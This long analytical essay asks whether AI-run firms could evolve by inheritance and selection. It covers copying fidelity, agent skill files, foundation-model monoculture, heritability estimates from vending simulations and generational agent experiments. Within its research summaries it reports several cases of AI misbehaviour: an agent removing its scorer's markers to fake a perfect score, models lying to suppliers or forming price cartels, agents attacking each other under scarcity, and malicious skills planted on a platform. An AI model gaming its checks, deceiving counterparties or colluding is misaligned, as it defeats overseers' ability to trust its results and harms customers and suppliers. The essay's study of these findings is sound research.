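Intel took deliberate copying unusually far. In the 1980s its factories' performance dropped whenever it moved a new process out of development, partly because each factory changed the equipment and recipes to suit itself. For one generation of chips, according to Intel (1998), the second and third factories needed several months of emergency work to catch up with the first. For the next generation, the factories took about a year to produce equal shares of working chips.

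Intel introduced a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They compared the new factory with the original at four levels: the gases, temperatures and pressures going in, the result of each step, small test structures, and the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate with an adjustment elsewhere. The first two factories to open under the policy had the same yields as the development line. When a subtle fault appeared, engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. These results come from Intel's own before-and-after account, which had no comparison group, and the chips also changed between generations.

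*Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) describes something closer to an experiment. Over eight years, Rank Xerox, Xerox's European arm, made three attempts to spread practices among its units in 15 countries. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer*, the first and third attempts succeeded and the second failed, although top managers supported all three equally. Szulanski's main explanation is that the second attempt had no working example for other units to copy. With only three attempts at one company, the failure could have had another cause, but the success of the third attempt makes a general loss of interest unlikely.

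*Reproducing Knowledge*, a larger study by Winter, Szulanski and two colleagues, covers nearly 2,500 American outlets of a franchise that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* gives the results of an earlier conference version. All the outlets opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that period. Headquarters recommended 12 products and the share of revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. An outlet whose product mix was one standard deviation further from the recommended one was twice as likely to fail, even after the team allowed for size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

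Outlets already in trouble might have tried other products out of desperation, though controlling for past growth should remove some of this effect. The team had no data on costs, so they couldn't tell which outlets were most profitable. Since only about 4% of the outlets closed, most of those that departed from the template must have survived.

Copying was much looser at Mail Boxes Etc., which sold the right to build a network of shops in a whole country. Each buyer received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* describes a study by Robert Jensen of buyers in 23 countries, who on average followed only about half of the steps. Buyers who followed 33 more steps opened about 20 more shops over eight years, after which the advantage faded. Good managers may be better at both following plans and opening shops, so the plan itself may explain less of the difference. The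 study is still a rare measurement of how much of a written template people follow.

### What digital copying removes

People copy businesses inaccurately partly because some knowledge is tacit, which means that the people who have it can use it but can't put it fully into words. An experienced engineer may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to explain how. Another reason is that nobody knows for certain which features of a business make it succeed, a problem called causal ambiguity. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that companies usually start by copying what they think is important, then discover that they left out things that matter and copied things that don't. One Intel factory had a door that led nowhere because it was copied from a factory where the same door led to another building.

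Digital copying largely removes the problem of tacit knowledge. An agent's know-how is in its model, prompts and memory, so a new firm that uses the same model and files has all of it, even if nobody could write it down. The knowledge of the firm's human workers can't be copied this way. A second AI-run café in Stockholm could have the same agent from its first day but would still have to train its own baristas.

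Causal ambiguity matters less when a founder can copy everything, but it becomes a problem again when something has to change. If a new firm replaces ten parts of its parent's configuration and does worse, any of 1,023 combinations of those parts could be responsible. With software, though, it is easy to restore the original and change one part at a time.

Even a perfect copy doesn't include the parent's customers, suppliers or reputation, and the new surroundings may not suit it. Szulanski describes a German chemical company that copied its processes exactly in Thailand and still ran into trouble because the water was different. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that anyone can add to an agent, have similar problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable*, ran automated checks on 138,133 public skill files and found at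 least one defect in 91.8% of them. Most defects were ordinary, such as vague descriptions or bloated instructions. But some files named a particular model or a folder on the author's computer, so an exact copy might not work elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a test on software projects in which adding skills brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse because the instructions conflicted with the project.

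Researchers could adapt Intel's four levels to check how closely a copied AI-run firm behaves like its parent. They would first compare the files, then each agent's responses to a standard set of tasks, then each department's results, and finally the whole firm's results.

### Exact copies and the supply of variation

Copying has to be very accurate if a firm's advantage depends on many parts at once. Suppose the best configuration has 335 parts, like the Mail Boxes Etc. plan, and leaves twice as many offspring as any other, but a single wrong part loses the whole advantage. If each part has a chance u of going wrong, the configuration can last only if

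2 × (1 − u)³³⁵ > 1

which requires u to be below about 0.2%. Software can easily copy this accurately. People who follow half of a plan can't, and franchises probably get by because many of the steps matter little and headquarters keeps the master copy.

However, a population that copies perfectly has only the variation it started with. An Intel speaker quoted by STVP (2024) said the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they think they should be free to tune their own factory. They can still propose improvements, but all factories adopt a change at the same time, so the factories never differ for long. Intel therefore learns as one firm, like the stationery chain with nightly updates. Intel also warns against exact copying when developing a new process, because that work calls for creativity.

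Some departures from the template seem to help. Jensen (2006) found that outlets varied significantly even in companies built on copying, and that moderate adaptation was associated with better performance, although adapting early or late in an outlet's life hurt it. The buyer of the Canadian rights to Mail Boxes Etc. copied the American model exactly for four years before changing it, and his network became the company's second largest. Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson (2019), in *Principles or templates*, studied 237 consulting projects and found that templates made projects more cost-effective, while general principles made them more responsive to customers. An AI-run firm could pass on a principle, such as keeping regular customers happy, and let each new firm work out its own refund policy.

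Early evidence on whether agents can supply useful changes themselves is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised the task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves brought no measurable benefit.

Even random copying errors can improve performance. In *Learning Through Inaccurate Replication*, Dietl, Martignoni and colleagues (2013) simulated a firm as a list of ten yes-or-no decisions whose effects depend on one another. The firm changed one decision at a time, keeping any change that helped, until no single change did. The researchers then reversed some decisions at random to simulate copying errors and let the firm search again. Over 100,000 runs, small errors slightly raised average performance in the long run, mainly by dislodging firms from poor solutions, though the solutions those firms found next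 were often still below average. This benefit depends on firms being harder to dislodge from good solutions than from bad ones. The simulation also included no other firms for the firm to learn from or compete with. A population can benefit even from errors that usually do harm, if failing firms close and others copy the rare successes.

### Traits that pass between unrelated firms

Intel's factories and the franchise outlets got their methods from their own company. Firms also acquire traits from firms other than their parents, as National Semiconductor did when it hired Fairchild's head of manufacturing. Competitors imitate what they can see, such as prices and shop layouts. A merger brings two sets of routines into one firm, and its managers have to choose between them or combine them.

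People struggle to move a practice between existing organizations, even within one company. Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 internal transfers in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices* and found, contrary to their expectation, that adapting a practice made it harder to move across a border. AI-run firms, by contrast, could exchange a prompt in seconds or download the same tools from a public library.

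This kind of copying is already common among skill files. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 of them and found that about two thirds matched at least one other file closely enough to count as clones. It classed 81,427 files as redundant, of which 20,016 were exact duplicates, so about three quarters of the copies differed in some way. One author replaced a security-testing skill's instructions and 26 blocks of code with links to 24 smaller skills, but left the original author's name in place. Exact copying is probably more common in use than in this collection, because people who use a skill unchanged usually have no reason to publish it again.

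In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two files had different authors. This figure may exaggerate how often authors copy each other, because a file that 100 people publish produces 4,950 pairs from only 99 copies. Two files may also match because both came from a third. The authors aren't necessarily AI-run firms, so the study is evidence about how easily components spread, not about how firms reproduce.

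Skills usually carry no version history or note of where they came from, so they lack most of the edit records an observer might use to trace the descent of AI-run firms. Zhu and colleagues also judged that 67% of the skills in the clone families they analysed had been superseded by a better version. Copying with changes had produced variation in quality, but the weaker versions were still in the collection.

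An AI-run firm could also copy another's behaviour without obtaining its files, through distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. A firm that trained a model on a competitor's replies to customers might get agents that handle complaints much as the competitor's do, even if neither firm could describe how they do it. The model would not learn behaviour that is absent from the replies, such as how the competitor bargains with suppliers.

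### Averages and whole components

Whether all this mixing destroys variation depends on how firms combine what they take. Suppose each new firm picks two existing firms at random and sets its refund limit at the average of theirs, x and y. If the limits have variance V, the variance among new firms is

Var((x + y) / 2) = (V + V) / 4 = V / 2

Half of the variance disappears in every round, so only about 0.1% is left after ten rounds. If half of the firms start with a refund limit of $20 and half with $100, the standard deviation falls from $40 to $1.25, and nearly every firm's limit ends up close to $60. The average hasn't changed, but selection has almost no variation left to act on. Critics raised the same problem with the theory of Darwin, who didn't know about genes.

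New changes can replace some of the lost variation. If they add variance M each round, the total variance settles at 2M, the level at which averaging removes as much as the changes add. Random changes with a standard deviation of $2 would therefore keep the spread of refund limits at about $2.80, far below the original $40.

Copying whole components avoids the problem. If each new firm copies the complete refund rule of one of the two firms, chosen at random, about half of the new firms will have the $20 limit and half the $100 limit. The variance stays the same on average, except that a small population loses some by chance. A firm can also copy its refund rule from one source and its purchasing prompt from another, combining two improvements that no firm had together before.

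Mixing can also separate parts that work well only together. If a new firm chooses between two sources by coin toss for each of five such parts, it gets all five from the right source once in 32 times. If the parts come as a single package, so that one toss decides all five, it gets them from the right source half the time. Skills are such packages, and people often copy them nearly whole. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an author added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill and left the original 10,600-character workflow unchanged.

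AI-run firms would probably do both kinds of mixing, because they could easily copy pieces of text and average numbers such as refund limits. An agent that wrote a compromise between two firms' policies would be blending the policies, and a developer who merged two models by averaging their weights would be blending the models.

### Bacteria and the loss of lineages

Copying whole components preserves variation, but a firm assembled from many sources has no obvious parent. Its success also may not lead to more firms like it, because the next founder will choose a different mixture of components.

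Bacteria still evolve although they exchange genes with distant relatives, and antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. But a bacterium that divides also passes nearly all of its genes to both daughter cells, and it acquires foreign genes only occasionally. If a fraction h of a firm's parts comes from outside the lineage in each generation, the fraction that still descends from the founding firm after n generations is

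(1 − h)ⁿ

Let h be the share of its parts that each new firm takes from outside its main parent. When h is 1%, about 61% of the original firm's parts remain after 50 generations. When h is 50%, only 3% remain after five. The bacterial case therefore supports the claim that AI-run firms can evolve, but only if new firms take most of their parts from one parent.

Even if whole organizations aren't copied faithfully, selection could still act on their components. A skill can have its own line of descent whichever firms use it, as a resistance gene does, but it may spread for reasons other than helping those firms. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple keyword search, which ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description met the official standard and 82.6% when it didn't, so a skill could become common just because its description meets the standard. Some skills are designed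 to do harm. Zhu and colleagues mention an incident in January 2026 that introduced more than 1,200 malicious skills into OpenClaw, an agent platform. Agents might therefore choose some skills more and more often while the firms that use them don't improve. Selection on skills would favour better-run firms only if agents chose skills by how well earlier users had done with them.

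## How shared foundation models limit heritable variation

AI-run firms that never exchange prompts or skills may still rent the same foundation model. Training a leading model costs far more than renting one, so most firms will probably choose from a handful of models. The more of a firm's behaviour the model determines, the less variation there is among firms for selection to act on.

### How few models firms use

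The corporate card company Ramp tracks which AI developers its American business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Since 56.8% paid for any AI, at least half of the businesses paying for AI paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Four lines of models from these two developers (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending.

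A company that pays for several models may still use only one for each job. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter, where software can choose among many developers' models, used two or more models in the latest month of data. A small AI-run firm is probably more like one of these applications than like a large company whose departments each choose their own software.

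Surveys of larger companies disagree about which developer leads but agree that there are few. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), from an investor in Anthropic, gives Anthropic 32% of business use, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta's Llama 9% and DeepSeek 1%. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a survey of 100 chief information officers, who expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. If p is each developer's share, the number of equally popular developers that would give the same concentration is

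1 / Σp²

This is between four and five for the first set of shares and just under three for the second.

All these figures describe firms that people run. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people still direct most of it. AI-run firms might spread their purchases across more providers, but they would face the same prices and the same few leading models.

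### Algorithmic monoculture

A single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

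In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each can use a shared algorithm or make its own ranked list. If both use the algorithm, the second to choose gets the second name on the algorithm's list. If it had made its own list, it could usually have hired its own first choice. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the model's assumptions imply that the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

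The loss in overall welfare from monoculture may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on this loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to welfare there. But for evolution, the firms' incentives matter more than the size of the loss. If each firm does best by choosing the shared algorithm, competition will remove variation without anyone intending it, and no single firm will have a reason to restore it.

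### How similarly different models behave

A market that uses several models keeps more variation only if the models behave differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. Among 349 models that answered another 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, versus 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Choosing a different developer may therefore add less variety as models improve. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases.

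Models may also agree because some questions mislead everyone. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would count as question difficulty. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, and the correlation between them appeared only after they added other developers' models. They couldn't tell whether shared blind spots or question difficulty explained the agreement.

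A mistake that every firm makes gives none of them a selective advantage, whether it comes from shared training or from a hard problem. Demand forecasts could contain such mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Shops that relied on forecasts with such correlated errors would tend to overstock the same goods at the same time.

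Most business decisions, like open-ended requests, don't have a single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from the same model to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two AI-run shops could easily end up with nearly the same advertisement, even if they used different models.

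Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests. Among pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, 20% to 32% score above 0.8. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the models also produced 36 rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Firms that share a model could therefore still differ if their prompts brought out its rarer answers.

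Agents may be slow to use that freedom. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had humans and language models play games that rewarded either matching or differing. The models matched very well and adjusted to the rewards, but they were worse than humans at staying different when the game rewarded it. An AI-run shop that would profit from stocking what its neighbours don't might have the same trouble.

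### Dividing up the variance

Suppose firms in a market use many unrelated models, and the variance in some behaviour, such as the size of their discounts, is 100 units. The choice of model accounts for 60 units, the rest of the configuration for 25 and accumulated memory for 15, and the three effects add up. If every firm moves to the same model, the 60 units disappear and 40 remain. Memory is heritable only if offspring receive it, so if new firms start with an empty memory, just 25 of the 40 units are heritable.

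A market with n equally common, unrelated models would on average keep

60 × (1 − 1/n)

units of the variance that comes from models. The table assumes that new firms keep their parent's model and prompts.

| Models in use | Variance from models | Heritable variance if memory passes on | Heritable variance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 60 | 100 | 85 |
| Three | 40 | 80 | 65 |
| One | 0 | 40 | 25 |

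If a firm's number of offspring rises steadily with the trait, the change from selection in each round is proportional to the heritable variance. A fall from 85 units to 25 would slow evolution to less than a third of its earlier speed, while a fall to 65 would slow it by only about a quarter. Three models would therefore allow much faster evolution than one, provided they are unrelated. If similarity between them halved the variance they contribute, they would add 20 units instead of 40. Selection would also have only three options, and once the best model had replaced the others, that variance would be gone until a developer released a new one.

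The figures of 60, 25 and 15 are invented, but Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) measured something similar in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents, each with a persona made up of a name, a short biography and some earlier posts. They rotated the personas among different models and counted the comments each agent's posts received.

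With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments per post and the persona 8.6%. With three, the figures were 15.6% and 7.0%, and with four, 31.7% and 5.6%. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. Every four-model network included these two, the most and least popular models, but most two-model networks didn't. The rise in the model's share may therefore partly reflect which models took part, as well as how many. Most of the variance had other causes. The results support the idea that models matter a great deal, but because a persona contains much less than a firm's full configuration, they don't show how much prompts and workflows would matter in a business.

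### When a provider updates its model

An update to a shared model can change every firm that depends on it at once. If an update helps each of the four AI-run firms catch 10 percentage points more of the mistakes in its invoices, their average rises from 25% to 35%, although no firm has closed or founded another. In the Price equation, the whole gain belongs to the transmission term, and the selection term is zero. New firms also benefit, but they get the improvement from the provider, whichever firm founded them. The update therefore acts like a change in the firms' environment, and the improvement is neither inherited nor selected.

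Model updates can also change how a firm's customers behave. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites research by Allouah and colleagues on AI shopping agents, in which model updates substantially shifted products' market shares. A shop that sold to such agents could lose its advantage after an update without changing anything itself.

The best available model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines many tests of language models, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If AI-run firms always used the leading model and took a year to found new firms, the leader would change about seven times in each generation. A prompt that worked well because of one model's particular behavior could stop being useful before any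 offspring inherited it. Many firms would switch less often, since a narrow lead may not justify the trouble, but they would still have to switch if a provider withdrew the version they preferred.

### The shared genetic code

Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins, yet they have evolved into organisms as different as bacteria and whales. Shared machinery therefore limits variation but does not eliminate it. The code allows about 10¹³⁰ sequences for a protein of 100 amino acids. One foundation model can likewise run an enormous number of configurations, so the 25 or 40 units that remain in the example could be enough for evolution.

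A foundation model contributes more to behaviour than the genetic code does. A cell can't make a protein it has no gene for, but an agent with no instructions about refunds will still decide whether to give one, and other agents on the same model will probably make a similar decision. Firms that share a model therefore differ reliably only where their configurations make them differ. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations, an agent's word choice was enough to identify its model 92% of the time but its persona only 33%.

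The genetic code is extremely stable, partly because changing it would alter many proteins at once and usually kill the cell. A new foundation model can similarly change what every inherited prompt does. Cumulative selection might therefore work better with an older model that stayed the same for years than with a series of more capable ones, even if firms performed worse with the older model at first.

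### Open weights and fine-tuning

Firms can also vary the model itself by fine-tuning an open-weight model on their own records. They no longer give up much performance by doing so, because Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Some companies already do this. The investor Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that Cursor, which makes coding software, turned the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 into its own model, Composer. Harvey, a legal AI company, fine-tuned Kimi 2.6 and raised its success rate on 100 legal tasks from 11% to 15%, while Anthropic's Opus scored 14%. The one-task difference from Opus could easily be luck, but the fine-tuned model cost $84 and Opus cost $954.

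Fine-tuned weights suit natural selection well because a parent firm can pass them on and no provider can change them remotely. How much variation they add is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently derived from the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The newer one had been adapted to handle images, so training aimed at business decisions might change a model's answers more.

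A firm that kept its own weights would fall behind as better models appeared. It could train a newer model on the same records, but its offspring would then inherit those records and the training method instead of the weights. Earlier improvements would carry over only to the extent that the new model learned them from the records.

### Selection on models rather than firms

If models account for most of the differences between firms, selection may act mainly on models. Models differ from one another, customers' choices affect how many copies of each a developer runs, and a new version often resembles the same developer's previous one. Their popularity also changes quickly. According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, the share of businesses paying Anthropic quadrupled in the year to April 2026, to 34.4%, and by October it was 44.8%.

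This growth didn't require any firms to close or reproduce, because existing firms could switch providers or add a second one. Ramp (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI provider, and that 52% of businesses using either Anthropic or OpenAI used both. When an AI-run firm switches or adds a model, it acquires what may be the most important part of its configuration by horizontal transfer. Switching also weakens selection among firms, because a firm that does badly on one model can try another instead of failing.

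Selection on models, like selection on skills, needn't favour the ones that help firms multiply. Customers may prefer a model because it is cheap or fast, and developers design its successors deliberately, with only a few competitors to learn from. To tell which kind of selection was at work, researchers would need to record how each model spread. Suppose the number of firms using a model rises from 40 to 60 out of 100. If 20 existing firms switched to it, selection among firms contributed nothing. If 20 firms using other models closed because they performed worse, and firms using this model founded 20 new ones that kept it, selection among firms could explain the whole rise.

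## Experiments with repeated runs and generations of AI agents

To find out how much of a firm's success comes from its configuration, researchers need to start the same configuration more than once, which they can do in a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, and ran every model five times with the same instructions. Agents had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee.

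The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, the agent treated an undelivered order as delivered, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account. This run had the same starting configuration as the most profitable one, so copying the starting files of the most profitable run would have given an investor no advantage over copying those of the worst.

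### How much of success a copy could inherit

We can estimate how much success a copy would inherit by comparing the spread within configurations with the spread between them. Let V_W be the variance among runs of the same configuration, and V_B the variance among the configurations' true averages. Then

heritability = V_B / (V_B + V_W)

The formula applies if a parent and its offspring have the same configuration and chance affects their results independently. Heritability is 1 if every run of a given configuration ends the same way, and 0 if all configurations do equally well on average.

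*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow this calculation. In its simulation, one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Five models completed three runs each with the same prompts and tools, so the configurations differed only in their models.

| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
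| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

The average of the squared standard deviations gives a V_W of about 810. The variance of the five averages is about 7,754, but some of that is due to chance because each average comes from only three runs. Subtracting a third of V_W to correct for this gives a V_B of about 7,484 and a heritability of 0.90.

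Most of this heritability comes from one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Without it, heritability falls to 0.39. If a firm finished 50,000 yuan above average, its offspring would finish about 45,000 above average in a market with all five models, but only about 19,000 above average in a market with the other four. If every firm used GPT-6.1 Sol with the same prompts, heritability would be zero. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few models and runs.

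Andon Labs' official leaderboard for *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Vending-Bench, is harder to use. It lists average bank balances after a simulated year, with GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026 at $15,515 ± $1,074. Heritability among the top ten models is about 0.77 if the ± figures are standard deviations, or about 0.34 if they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. The full list has 63 models, including much weaker ones, so heritability across all of them is probably higher. Some of the spread among runs of the same model also comes from the simulation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that runs are partly random because another AI model writes the suppliers' replies.

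New firms in a real market would probably inherit less of their parents' success than these figures suggest. All the AutoVend runs used one simulated world with the same 20 sites, whereas a real subsidiary might open in a worse location than its parent. But the estimates also leave out any inheritance through prompts, which didn't vary, or memory, which each run started without.

Inherited memory might not help much yet. In 13 of the 15 AutoVend runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although changing conditions may explain part of this. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put more of a product into its machines than the warehouse held. It corrected the error at once, then made the same one five days later. *AhaBench* (2026), another vending simulation, would allow a direct test. Its agents know the past only through the current state of the business and summaries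 of up to eight recent events. Researchers could give a parent firm's summaries to a new firm and see whether it does better than one that starts without them.

### Profit and the number of offspring

The most profitable configuration wouldn't necessarily produce the most firms. Each AutoVend run cost about $240 in model-provider fees with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $3 with DeepSeek. An owner with $240 for computing could run one GPT firm and gain about 269,000 yuan, or run 80 DeepSeek firms and gain about 7.5 million yuan. But the 80 firms would also need 3.2 million yuan in starting capital. GPT firms would therefore multiply faster than DeepSeek firms if capital were scarce, but more slowly if computing were.

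Competition can also change how configurations rank. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran six times alone, and then all three competed at the same location in four games. Grok 4.7 earned about $1,300 more than Claude Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but slightly less when they competed. GPT-6 Sol did best in both settings.

A firm that moves to the next version of its model may also lose traits it would otherwise have passed on. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If profit decided which firms multiplied, a habit of lying could spread along with GPT-6 Sol even if the lying added nothing to profit.

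### Generations of agents

None of these vending businesses founded another. Other experiments have generations, but the researchers supplied the means of reproduction in all of them. These experiments can show what happens to a population that reproduces, but not whether firms would acquire the ability to reproduce.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game over ten generations. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another agent, which received twice that amount. Everyone did better if everyone gave, but each agent could gain by keeping its own resources. After each generation, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the others. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

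Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also differed between runs of the same model. The Claude groups' improvement built up from one generation to the next, but selection may not have caused it. Each new agent could read six surviving strategies and write a better one, and it might have done so even if the survivors had been chosen at random. The main experiments compared models and tested the effect of punishment, but did not include random selection for comparison. New agents also drew on all the survivors at once, so none had a single parent.

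In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami gave agents more control over reproduction. The agents lived in a simulated world where they used energy and died if they ran out. They could gather resources, share them, attack one another or reproduce. When resources were plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. Under extreme scarcity, those using the strongest models attacked others in over 80% of cases. The study measured how existing models behave under different conditions. It didn't measure whether later generations outperformed earlier ones, and it had no control without selection because it wasn't testing for selection.

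*OpenLife*, a later experiment by the same two researchers, Masumori and Doi, and their colleagues, ran six agents for about twelve weeks on the internet rather than in a closed simulation. Each agent had a budget that it needed to keep running. The agents developed distinct characters, which is a form of variation, and earned some outside income. The population was too small and the run too short for any inherited difference to spread.

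The clearest recent case of improvement over generations involves much simpler agents. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work by Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute, who let populations of up to tens of thousands of agents evolve over millions of time steps. Each agent had a small neural network instead of a language model, and its offspring inherited the network with random changes. Nobody trained the agents or scored their behaviour, and those that gathered more food and water reproduced more.

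Where food and water were far apart, agents with good enough senses evolved the ability to travel between them. Useful behaviours lasted in large worlds but sometimes vanished by chance in small ones. John describes comparisons only between different senses and different sizes of world, so this study also seems to lack a control without selection. However, the agents couldn't learn during their lives or rewrite their own networks, so selection is a much more likely cause of their behaviour than it is in the donor game.

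The effect of population size matches a general result in population genetics. An inherited advantage usually prevails over chance only if it is larger than about

1 / N

where N is the number of members. With 12 members, a trait needs to raise the number of offspring by more than about 8%, while with 10,000 members, 0.01% can be enough. A few dozen AI-run firms might therefore keep large improvements, such as a much better model, and lose most of the small ones.

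### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The experiment closest to copying a configuration is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with one coding agent, built on a foundation model that never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and the agent rewrites its own code, including its tools and workflow. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer existing offspring are more likely to be picked as parents.

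The researchers chose the tests used to score the agents. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Later agents kept and extended tools that earlier ones had written, so improvements accumulated. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents. A process that kept only the current best version would have discarded them, but the archive kept them, which allowed the population to pass through lower scores on the way to higher ones.

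The researchers also ran a version that had no archive and always modified the latest agent, whatever its score. It did much worse than the full system. This version is nearly a control without selection, but it also removed branching, so we can't tell how much selection and branching each contributed. A better control would keep the archive and choose parents at random.

Selection also favoured whatever raised the score. In a separate trial, agents scored higher for not inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect invented results. The same problem could arise in a population of firms if an owner copied those with the best reported profits and some had learned to falsify their reports.

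The archive also differs from a market in that weak agents stay in it at no cost and without displacing others. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, alpha, the degree to which one individual's reproduction reduces another's, is low. A firm that scored worse than its parent might have to close before it had offspring, which would make it harder for a market to reach improvements that require worse intermediate versions.

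### Tierra, Avida and open environments

Researchers had evolved computer programs for decades before language models existed. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1991, short programs copied themselves, with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, including its ability to copy itself, but he didn't score the programs. Parasites soon evolved. They had lost part of their own copying code and used other programs' code instead. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, but major novelties later became rare.

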